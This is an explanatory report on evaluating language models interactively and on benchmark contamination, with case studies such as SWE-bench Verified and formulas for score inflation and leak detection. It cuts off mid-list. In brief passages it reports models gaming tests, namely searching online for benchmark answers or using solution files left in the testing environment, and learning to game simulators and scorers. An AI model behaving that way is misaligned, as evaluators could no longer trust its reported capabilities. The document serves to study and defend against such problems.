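# Interactive tests of language models on scenarios absent from their training data

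## What makes an evaluation interactive, and what makes a scenario unseen?

A language model is a computer program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Researchers have usually tested these programs with lists of questions that have known answers, and the lists are often public. Developers train models largely on public text, so the questions and answers can end up in the training data, and a high score may then reflect little more than that exposure. One response is to test models through interaction, in situations that were not in their training data. The tester puts the model into a conversation, a game or a task with a user, and scores the interaction.

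### From training to a score

Test questions can enter a model's training at any of the stages described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers first collect and clean text from across the internet. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, typically by predicting the next piece of text, and an algorithm uses its errors to adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. In post-training, developers prepare the model for use by training it further on smaller, chosen datasets (fine-tuning) or by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good outputs (reinforcement learning). The rewards can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks.

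The most common kind of test is the static benchmark, a fixed set of items with fixed prompts, in which the model answers each item once and receives a score. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a static benchmark as a set of prompts, their expected outputs and a scoring function that compares the model's outputs with the expected ones. If the function gives 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, the model's score is the average over all items.

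The particular items in a test matter mainly as evidence of a broader ability, such as answering graduate-level science questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, the international network of government AI evaluators, calls this ability the "measurement construct" and advises testers to define it before they run anything. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction in statistical terms. It separates benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the fixed items, from generalized accuracy, the success rate across the wider universe of similar questions.

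A model that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly has a benchmark accuracy of 80%. If the 200 questions are a random draw from the wider universe of questions, the standard error of the model's generalized accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 74 to 86%. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and NIST found such pairs among the 22 models it analysed. But the calculation assumes that the 200 questions are typical of the universe for the model being tested. If the model was trained on those questions and none of the others, they are no longer typical, and a wider margin of error does not correct for that.

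Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose the training data contains a prompt asking for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, and the test uses the same prompt with an opening line telling the model that it is a helpful code assistant. Chen and colleagues still count that item as contaminated. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about such rewordings, because it is hard to tell whether the model recalled the answer or reasoned its way to it.

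Leakage is a broader term that covers any way test material reaches the model, in training or during the test. It can happen even when the training data contains no test material. NAAIMES, for example, warns of models that search online for benchmark answers during a test or find solution files left in the testing environment.

The obvious defence is a held-out set, meaning test scenarios that the tester keeps from model developers and the public. NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, scores models on data developers cannot access, starting with models that handle both images and text in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Some older benchmarks publish the questions and withhold only the answers. That protects less, because a developer can still work out the answers and train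 on them.

### One refund, tested in three forms

Suppose a customer hires a bicycle for the day, pays 30 euros and brings it back after two hours. The shop gives no refund for early returns unless the bicycle broke and the customer reported the fault the same day, in which case it refunds the full price. This customer's chain snapped, and she rang the shop at eleven.

A multiple-choice version puts all of this into one prompt, followed by three options: nothing, half the price or the full 30 euros. The model picks the full price, which ends the test.

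For a scripted dialogue, the tester splits the same facts into three customer messages and writes them all beforehand. The customer asks for her money back, then mentions the chain, then the phone call. The model replies after each message, but its reply doesn't change the next one. A model that asks a sharp question about the early return gets the same message about the chain as a model that gives an irrelevant reply.

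In the interactive form, the customer's first message only demands a refund. She is played by a second language model, called a simulated user, which is given her story and instructed to disclose the chain and the phone call only when asked. The tested model can also check the shop's call log and enter a refund in the accounts. If it asks why she came back early, she mentions the chain. If it then asks whether she reported the fault, she mentions the call, which it can check in the log. If it quotes the no-refunds rule straight away, she gives up without revealing the facts that would have changed the answer.

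A scenario specifies the setting, rules, hidden facts, goal and success condition of such a test. Here the success condition might be that the model checks the log and then puts 30 euros back in the accounts. A trajectory, also called a transcript, trace or log, is the full record of one interaction, including messages, actions, tool results and changes of state. The harness is the software around the model during a test, which supplies prompts, memory and tools. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that anyone who tests an agent (a model that works towards a goal with tools) is testing the model and its harness together.

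Scoring an interaction requires more than an answer key. In one example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a successful booking, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. In Anthropic's worked example, a model handles a refund for an annoyed customer. Software checks that the accounts show the refund, that the model verified the customer's identity, that the refund was no more than 100 dollars, and that the interaction took no more than ten turns. A judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's responses or trajectories, assesses whether the explanation was clear and whether the reply showed empathy.

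A model's results also vary from one run to the next, so testers repeat each scenario. If the runs are independent, a model that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. The lower figure matters to a shop that uses the model to serve customers all day.

### When a test counts as interactive

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as a mapping E: X → Y, where X is everything the evaluator accepts as evidence, Y is the range of possible judgments (a score, a ranking, pass or fail, a written diagnosis) and E is the procedure for getting from one to the other. In the multiple-choice version of the refund, X contains a single chosen option and E compares it with the key. The paper calls an evaluation interactive when X includes trajectories from consequential interaction and E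 turns those trajectories into judgments about how the whole system performs.

"Consequential" is the most important word here. The system has to operate in a loop with something outside it, such as a tool, an environment, a user or another agent. Its earlier actions have to at least partly determine what it encounters next, and that dependence has to matter for the evaluation. These requirements rule out three things that are often mistaken for interaction.

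- **Scripted turns.** The refund dialogue with three prepared messages has several turns, but no reply by the model changes any of them.
- **Hidden tool calls.** A model that uses a calculator on the way to its multiple-choice answer has sat an ordinary test with a calculator. Looking into the call log is different, because the result is new evidence about the customer and changes what the model should do next.
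- **Private reasoning.** A model may write pages of notes to itself and correct its own draft, but nothing outside it answers back. Xuan and colleagues allow that such notes can be useful evidence where the test protocol exposes them. They do not make the test interactive.

The label "agent" doesn't show that a test is interactive either. A test that runs a model's finished program only to check whether it works still evaluates a final answer, however complex the software around it.

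The definition also affects which claims a score can support. Two models might both pay the customer her 30 euros, one after asking two questions and checking the log, the other at once without asking anything. An evaluator that reads only the accounts would score them equally, which is fair for a claim that the model arrives at the right refund but misleading for a claim that it establishes the facts before paying. Xuan and colleagues found that existing interactive benchmarks mostly measure final success, even though many of them record the whole trajectory. They would keep outcome scores, and they consider a static test cheaper, cleaner and easier to reproduce when a fixed prompt and a final answer already contain the relevant evidence.

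NAAIMES uses a broader definition, in which multi-turn evaluations are those that use successive queries, as in a chatbot conversation, instead of a single static prompt. The scripted refund dialogue fits that definition, and such a test can be a good way to check whether a model keeps track of what a customer said earlier. The stricter definition is more useful for the problem of leaked test items, because a model can memorise every customer message in a scripted dialogue, in order, along with a good reply to each. Interaction makes that kind of memorising harder, though Xuan and colleagues warn that models can learn to game simulators and scorers instead.

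*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, uses a criterion close to that of Xuan and colleagues. It defines an evaluation as interactive if the model's actions influence future states, observations or rewards "beyond a single test instance". Taken literally, that phrase would exclude a refund conversation that starts afresh with every run, but the surrounding discussion is about actions that shape later observations within a trajectory, which suggests a looser reading. The two definitions mostly agree on that reading, though Xuan and colleagues also require that this influence matter for the judgment.

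### How new is new?

An unseen scenario is one that was not in the training data, either exactly or as a close variant, so whether a scenario is unseen depends on the model. If someone posted the bicycle-hire scenario online in April, it may be unseen for a model that finished training in March but not for its successor. Researchers who built test environments for other kinds of AI reached the same view. *NovelGym* (2024) treats novelty as "agent-relative", and *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) holds that something can be novel only in comparison with something else. The military study gives the example of an AI agent that has learned that missiles have a maximum range of 50 kilometres and then meets one that travels 51. Strictly speaking, that is novel, but so is every situation. A claim that a scenario is unseen therefore needs some account of how similar it can be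 to the training data and still count as unseen.

Rewording a training item does not make it an unseen scenario. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of an open model, Olmo 3, for "semantic duplicates", training items that are worded differently from a test item but have the same core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. In one pair, both items were functions that flatten a nested list, though their code looked very different. When the researchers trained models on duplicates of half of a benchmark, accuracy could rise on the other half too, while scores on related benchmarks mostly did not change. A model can therefore do better on a test item that is absent from its training data in any wording, because the data contain duplicates of other items from the same benchmark,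 an effect the researchers call shallow generalization.

It helps to separate three degrees of novelty, all of which the bicycle shop can supply.

A new instance of a known task keeps the same shop and rules but changes the case. For example, the next customer paid 45 euros and his brakes failed, but he reported it a day late, so he gets nothing.

When the setting and the facts are both new, only the general kind of job stays the same. The model now works for a boatyard with its own price list and refund policy, and a tide table that determines whether an early return was the customer's fault. It has to find out these details, but its general knowledge of refunds still helps.

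Knowing how shops usually work no longer helps a model much when the rules are new. For example, the shop might take stamps instead of money, and every refund might put the next customer in debt. The model might also have to discover by trial what each of its buttons does and what counts as finishing.

A model can succeed at one degree of novelty and fail at another. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes a small model of 1.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to write plans (sequences of actions that reach a goal) in a formal language. It did well on new problems from the domains it had trained on, but produced no valid plans for 500 problems from two domains absent from that training. Its syntax was correct and it rarely broke an action's preconditions, but it went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The researchers stress that they tested only one small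 model on two unseen domains, and the result is weak evidence about today's largest systems. It does show that a test made only of new problems from the training domains could have missed this failure.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, uses in-domain tests with unseen tasks from environments in which the agent trained, and out-of-domain tests with whole environments in which it never trained, where states, actions and dynamics may all differ. The military study uses a finer scale with eight levels, which has new objects near the bottom and new rules and goals near the top.

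Two cautions apply to any such scale. First, much of this research measures novelty against only part of a model's training. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) defines generalizability in terms of how far tasks and environments differ from the fine-tuning data, so a scenario can count as new even if the pre-training text describes it in full. Second, a new scenario may not require the model to adapt, because, as *NovelGym* points out, an aspect of the world can be both new to an agent and irrelevant to it. Changing the bicycle's color and the customer's name produces a scenario that no model has seen, but it doesn't test anything the original scenario didn't.

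The degree of novelty determines which universe of questions, in NIST's sense, a score applies to, so more novelty is not always better. Testing a model on new customers at one shop supports a claim about that shop, and testing it on new shops supports a claim about refunds in general. The shop with stamps tests a different ability, learning unfamiliar rules, which may matter little to a business that wants a model to handle ordinary complaints.

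### Interactive and unseen are separate properties

Xuan and colleagues explicitly exclude novelty from their definition of an interactive evaluation. A live benchmark, whose makers keep replacing old questions with new ones, is still static if it scores only final answers. Similarly, if a tester invents a refund policy and writes a multiple-choice question about it, no existing model has seen the question, but it is still not interactive.

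An interactive test can also use a scenario the model has already seen. Suppose the tester publishes the interactive refund scenario, including the simulated user's instructions, and a developer trains its next model on it. The test is still interactive because the customer reveals the broken chain only in answer to a question. But if the new model asks about the chain straight away, the tester cannot tell from the trajectory alone whether that question came from general skill with refunds or from training on this scenario.

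## How do test items get into training data, and what do they do to scores?

A developer can unknowingly train a model on a published test, because test material can get into the training data in several ways.

### Routes into the training data

The most familiar route is the web crawl. People copy published test questions into papers, forums and code repositories, and crawlers collect the copies for training. *LatestEval* (2023) cites a 2021 comparison between C4, a large web crawl, and GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Depending on the test, C4 contained the full text of under 2% to over 50% of the items. According to the *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), a public database of such findings held 432 cases by 2024, 317 of them involving test sets. These counts depend on what contributors happened to look for, so they are weak evidence of how common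 contamination is.

Developers can also create the overlap themselves by taking training data and test questions from the same collection. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions (38.9%) shared 13 consecutive words or word fragments with the training data, because both came from one pool of logic puzzles. The software used to check the other sources for overlap had skipped this pool, which the researchers had assumed was only for testing.

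Some test questions enter training data as paraphrases. Many benchmarks come with a separate set of practice questions, and some developers add paraphrases of these to the training data. The German consortium behind Soofi S, an open German-English model released in July 2026, did this for 25 benchmarks. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclose in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that the training data also contained paraphrases of the real test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, in English and machine-translated German. Outsiders found these shortly after the release when they examined the published training data. The paraphrased questions included some from GPQA Diamond, the subset on which the consortium had reported scores.

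GPQA's test questions got into the training data because the consortium's software chose files by name. GPQA has no practice questions, and the website that hosts it gives its single file of test questions the default name "train". The same mistake let in test questions from three other benchmarks, though the consortium hadn't reported scores on those.

Nothing in the training run revealed the leak. The model's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 during the training phase that included the paraphrases. Over the same phase, its score rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and by 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics questions. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) had initially reported a 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond over an Nvidia model with the same architecture. The consortium has since withdrawn its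 GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison. It is unclear how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak. The paraphrases of all 25 benchmarks made up only about 0.05% of the data for that training phase.

A model can also learn the material behind a test without seeing any test items. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained Grok 4.5 jointly with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which had acquired Cursor. The model launched on July 8 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses in a footnote that an earlier snapshot of the company's codebase accidentally entered the training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark. Cursor said the exact impact was unclear and left the CursorBench score out of the announcement, although the caption on its product page still listed the benchmark among Grok 4.5's results.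 The company removed the snapshot from the data for future models and began a larger update of the benchmark. Its figures for the later Grok 4.7 use a newer version, CursorBench 4.1.

The announcement doesn't explain how CursorBench tasks relate to that codebase. But a model trained on a codebase may go straight to a file that other models would have to search for, which is leakage even if the snapshot contained no CursorBench tasks.

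Evaluators can also supply the test items, as Balloccu and colleagues pointed out in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024). Researchers typed benchmark questions into a commercial chatbot to test it, and a company that trains on its users' conversations then has those questions, even if they were never on the web. Usage data can be a large part of a training set. Cursor describes trillions of tokens (words or word fragments) of data that record how users and coding agents work with software. An interactive test would give the model's provider much more than a question, since the provider receives every message the simulated user sends.

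A developer can also train on tasks made to resemble a benchmark, which may raise the score even if no test item enters the training data.

### A simple model of inflation

A short formula shows how much a leak can add to a score. Let p be the model's true success rate, the share of items it would get right without a leak. Let c be the share of items that leaked, and r the recall rate, the probability that the model recalls the answer to a leaked item.

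On an item that did not leak, the model succeeds with probability p. On a leaked item, it recalls the answer with probability r, and otherwise has to solve the item, which it does with probability p. Its success rate on leaked items is therefore r + (1 − r)p, which equals p + r(1 − p). Weighting the two kinds of item by their shares gives:

observed score = (1 − c)p + c[p + r(1 − p)] = p + c·r·(1 − p)

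The factor (1 − p) is there because recall only helps on items that the model would otherwise have got wrong.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 questions, a model has a true success rate of p = 0.50, a fraction c = 0.30 of the questions leaked into its training data, and it recalls the answers to a fraction r = 0.80 of those. Without the leak, it would get 100 questions right. It recalls the answers to 48 of the 60 leaked questions, but it would have solved half of those 48 anyway, so it gains 24. Its observed score is 124 out of 200, or 0.62. A second model that never saw any of the questions scores 0.58, which is its true success rate. The second model is therefore four points behind on the leaderboard, even though its true success rate is eight points higher.

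A bigger benchmark doesn't fix this. With 200 questions, chance could easily produce or hide a four-point gap. With 10,000, the same gap would be almost six times its standard error, so the wrong ranking would look well established.

If both models had seen the same items and recalled them equally well, their order would stay the same, because the formula raises the lower score more but never past the higher one. The second model would then score about 0.68 against 0.62, so a real gap of eight points would shrink to six. Rankings are most likely to be wrong when models differ in which items they have seen or how well they recall them. Models do differ in these ways in practice. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* removed the overlapping logic questions, scores changed by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the model.

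The formula assumes that leaked items are as hard for the model as the others, that recalled answers are correct and usable, and that whether the model recalls an item doesn't depend on whether it could have solved it. The second assumption is plausible for a multiple-choice letter but less so for a long program. If the third is wrong and the model mostly recalls items it could have solved anyway, the leak adds less, and the score in the example could be as low as 0.59. The score could reach 0.65 if the model mostly recalls items it would have failed. The ranking is wrong in either case, though only narrowly at 0.59.

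The formula assumes that leaked items don't affect scores on the rest of the benchmark, which is the assumption most likely to fail. If a leak produces the shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues described, the formula understates how much the leak inflates the overall score.

Outsiders cannot measure c or r for most commercial models because, as Chen and colleagues note, many developers keep their training data private. Experiments that deliberately insert test items into training data give some idea of r. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, some repeated 4 times and others up to 144 times. They kept another 10,000 questions out of the data for comparison. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion weights, answered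 52.1% of the held-out questions correctly and 67.6% of those included four times.

Every question in the second group had leaked, so c is 1 and the formula gives r = (0.676 − 0.521) / (1 − 0.521), or about 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.63 for twelve copies, 0.83 for somewhat over thirty and 0.90 for 144. The worked example's recall rate of 0.80 corresponds to about thirty copies of each question, at least for a model of this size. With four copies, the contaminated model in the example would score only about 0.55, so the ranking would be correct.

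The formula also gives a rough upper limit for the Soofi S case. If all of GPQA Diamond leaked and the leak caused the entire rise from 32.3 to 43.4, r would be about 0.16. The model probably also got better at science during that phase, in which case r was lower.

### SWE-bench Verified: leaked answers and faulty tests

The most prominent case of leakage involved SWE-bench Verified, and it occurred alongside a different defect. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and must write a change that fixes the problem. Tests that the model cannot see then determine whether it passes. The original human-written repair, known as the gold patch, and the projects'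 release notes are public.

Developers used SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of progress until February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended that others do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. One early sign of leakage was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 still included the parameter in its written reasoning and connected it with version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, the kind of detail found in the release notes.

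OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination on every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to vary its prompts and follow up on earlier answers. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the answer contained. Where the evidence of contamination was strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much.

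All three models reproduced material from at least some tasks:

- **GPT-5.2** received a task identifier and part of one sentence from the description, which concerned a missing username. It produced the exact repair, including a check for a missing password that the hint hadn't mentioned.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** named the file and method that a repair had changed in the astronomy library Astropy, quoted a comment from the code word for word and reproduced the four lines that the repair removed. Those lines were in the public code before the repair, so this is better evidence that the model remembered the codebase than that it remembered the solution.
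- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task identifier. It described the problem, which concerned usernames that end in a line break, and gave the corrected pattern for checking them.

This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much their scores rose. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so c remains unknown. And r concerns what a model recalls during an ordinary test, which is different from what it recalls under 15 turns of pointed questioning.

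The other defect was in the scoring. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One such task described a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

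OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

Leaked answers raise scores, while tests that fail correct solutions lower them. The two defects also interact. When a task's tests require an unstated function name, even a very good programmer has a success rate p near zero, so 1 − p is close to 1 and recalling the answer adds almost a full point. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen the problems were more likely to pass such underspecified tests. If the 82 faulty tasks really were impossible without having seen the problems, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most 83.6%. The best reported score had reached 80.9% by then. Near that level, further gains could easily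 come from models remembering more.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no complete gold patch. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Leakage was not the reason, but there are signs of it too. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to a note that OpenAI attached to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score in April, saying that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic attached a similar footnote to its results for Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra complains that the labs know enough to add these footnotes but keep advertising the scores.

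### When leaked items matter little

Test items in the training data don't always raise a score. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, searched two training corpora for text from 13 benchmarks and compared each model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the items that looked clean. Under the assumptions above, that difference equals c·r·(1 − p) in the formula. They found no significant difference on three benchmarks. For one of these they found no overlap with the training data, but for the other two up to about half of the items overlapped, apparently without helping any of the seven models.

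Singh and colleagues found large effects elsewhere. The biggest model, Llama 1 with 65 billion weights, gained an estimated 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The smaller Pythia models mostly gained an estimated 2 to 8 points. On two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, the Pythia models had no measurable gain, even though their training data overlapped with many of the items. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers have often underestimated contamination because their detection methods missed too much of it.

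These comparisons can mislead because items that appear on the web may be easier. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan in which models did 32 to 62.5% better on the programming problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. Some of that gap could be because common problems are easier. *LatestEval* notes that on some datasets models do no better on leaked items than on clean ones. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues chose the definition of overlap that gave the clearest effect, so their estimates may be somewhat too high.

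Bordt and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing which questions to leak into the training data. They found that leaked questions raise scores less as models train on more text. They measured training length in "Chinchillas", each equal to about 20 tokens per model weight and named after the model that popularised that ratio. In a model with 124 million weights, twelve copies of each question raised accuracy by 18 points when training lasted two Chinchillas and had no detectable effect when it lasted fifteen. Even 144 copies, inserted early, had no measurable effect after five more Chinchillas of fresh text. In a larger model, OLMo-7B, four copies raised scores by 17 points on average, and 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. Many recent models train for ten Chinchillas or more.

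Weight decay partly explains this forgetting. This standard technique shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, by a factor of 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ a constant. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, only about 5% of an early update's direct contribution remains after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues use this calculation to estimate that by the end of training, Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40%. They call this a heuristic, since early data also affects the course of later training. Forgetting also depended on new text, as some of the effect remained when the researchers kept repeating the same 100 million tokens.

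*Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a later experiment, also found that the effect of leaked questions can fade during training. But for questions that appeared 144 times, the effect was still statistically significant after training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. So "completely forgotten" is probably too strong for heavily repeated items.

The effect of contamination also depends on the form of the answer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million weights on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems that require a written solution. Up to ten copies barely changed scores, while around a hundred raised them about as high as they could go. Bordt and colleagues' model of almost the same size gained 11 points on multiple-choice questions from only four copies.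 A model reciting a long solution has many chances to make a mistake. If it has a 99% chance of producing each token correctly, it recites 100 tokens without error about 37% of the time and 400 tokens about 2% of the time. The gains in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

Schaeffer and colleagues' models trained on exact copies of test questions and were tested on reworded ones, whereas Soofi S trained on reworded questions and was tested on the originals, so their result can't be assumed to hold for paraphrased leaks like the one in Soofi S. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites experiments in which training on altered copies of test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean data from the same field.

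The main reason for caution about forgetting is that nearly all of this research stops at the end of pre-training, and people rarely use models in that state. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) took models of 0.5 to 4 billion weights and pre-trained them on a further 25 billion tokens, inserting five copies of a mathematics test set and a programming test set near the start. By the end, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over clean ones. When the researchers gave both groups the same clean post-training, the advantage returned, exceeding 2 points in all but one case and reaching about 4 in the smallest model. Fine-tuning raised scores only on the leaked benchmarks, while reinforcement learning also brought smaller gains on related benchmarks that had not leaked. Some of what the models learned from the test items was therefore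 useful on other problems.

These effects are small, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs. The further training was also short by Bordt and colleagues' standards, at a little over two Chinchillas for the smallest model and well under one for the largest, so the models may not have had enough time to forget. Still, a contaminated model can show no sign of contamination after pre-training.

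Models have the least time to forget test items that leak during post-training. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-weight model on 15,000 clean examples and another on a slightly smaller set that included six whole benchmarks, each repeated three times. The contaminated copy averaged 10.8 points higher on those benchmarks. On two of them, it also beat a third copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

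Most of these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading systems, and it is hard to know whether test items in the training data would raise a larger model's scores more or less. Bordt and colleagues found that, with the amount of training data fixed, a larger model gains more from the same number of copies: four copies added 5 points for their smallest model and 20 for their largest. But developers train large models on far more text, which gives the models more opportunity to forget the copies. A few copies from an early web crawl probably have little effect on such a model's scores, though repeated copies in its fine-tuning data could have a large effect.

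## Can leakage be detected, or a leaked benchmark repaired?

Researchers have tried to repair leaked benchmarks in two ways, with limited success. One is to identify the leaked items, drop them and score models on the rest. The other, for when the leaked items can't be identified, is to reword every item in the hope that memorised answers will stop helping.

Even when detection works, dropping leaked items causes a problem because different items leak to different models. Testers must either give each model a different test or keep only the items absent from every model's training data, and that set shrinks as new models come out.

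### Searching the training data

The most direct way to detect leakage is to search the training data for the test items. An exact search would miss a copy with one changed word, so developers look for shared runs of words. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) describes two such rules. One counts an item as contaminated if it shares 13 consecutive words with the training data, and the other does so if 70% of the item's eight-word runs appear there.

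Only someone with the training data can run this search, so outsiders can't run it for most commercial models. It also misses translations and thorough rewordings, so paraphrases like those in Soofi S's training data could easily get through. A search by meaning finds more of these, but it also flags harmless text on the same subject. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, add that developers typically filter their data at one point in time. Such a filter misses test material that arrives later, for example in text generated by an already contaminated model.

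Canary strings make the search easier. These are unique sequences of characters included in a benchmark's files, as in BIG-Bench. Developers can search for the string and remove any file that contains it. Outsiders can check whether a model reproduces it, which would be strong evidence that the model trained on those files. But Chen and colleagues point out that canaries only work if developers look for them, and a developer who wants a higher score can ignore them. People who copy a question into a forum post also tend to omit the string.

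### Asking the model to complete an item

A tester without the training data has to examine the model itself. The simplest test is to give the model the benchmark's name or the first half of an item and see whether it can reproduce the missing text. Shi and colleagues cite an early case in which ChatGPT reproduced test items word for word when told only the dataset's name and which part to recite. OpenAI used a more elaborate version of this test to probe models on SWE-bench Verified.

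The method requires only sending prompts, so it works on closed models. A long word-for-word match is good evidence of leakage, but the lack of one is weak evidence against it, because a model can have memorized that the answer to a question is "the full 30 euros" without being able to reproduce the question. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that such methods often have low recall, which means they miss many of the leaked items.

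### Min-K% Prob

Shi and colleagues proposed a test that can pick up fainter traces. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Text that the model has never seen usually contains a few surprising words with very low probabilities, and training on a text tends to make those words less surprising. Min-K% Prob therefore ignores most of the text and averages the log-probabilities of the least likely k% of tokens:

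Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only those least likely tokens, and E is their number. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. Shi and colleagues tried several values of k and chose 20.

The sentence "The shop refunds the full price if the chain snaps" has ten words, each counted here as one token. With k = 20, the score uses only the two least likely words. Say one model gives "refunds" a probability of 0.02, "chain" 0.01, and every other word more than that. The natural logarithms of the two lowest probabilities are −3.91 and −4.61, and the score is their average, −4.26. A second model gives the same two words 0.20 and 0.10, which are still its lowest, so its score is (−1.61 − 2.30) / 2, or −1.96. With a threshold of −3, the sentence counts as seen for the second model but not for the first.

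Neither model has seen the sentence "She said that she would be home in the morning", but its words are easy to predict, so the two least likely might have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.12. That gives a score of −2.01, and the test wrongly flags the sentence as seen. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% Prob tends to make this mistake with unseen text made of common words.

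The test requires the model's probability for every token of a supplied text, which many commercial services don't provide. Even with that access, the test is far from decisive. Shi and colleagues measured it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. On old and new Wikipedia pages about events, Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72, against 0.67 for a method based on the average over all tokens. Some of that performance may come from differences between old and new pages. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes a harder test, MIMIR, whose designers kept the differences between seen and unseen texts as small as possible.

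Shi and colleagues also planted 200 items from each of four benchmarks in data used to further train a 7-billion-weight model. Min-K% Prob achieved an average AUC of 0.86, only slightly better than the 0.84 achieved by averaging over all tokens. When the learning rate was ten times lower, the AUC on one of the benchmarks dropped from 0.91 to 0.64. Min-K% Prob failed on fine-tuned models in an experiment with KIEval, a test based on follow-up questions.

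### What a clean result is worth

Testers usually care about the whole benchmark rather than single questions, so pooling weak signals from many items should help. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods that do this on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct.

The three methods failed for different reasons:

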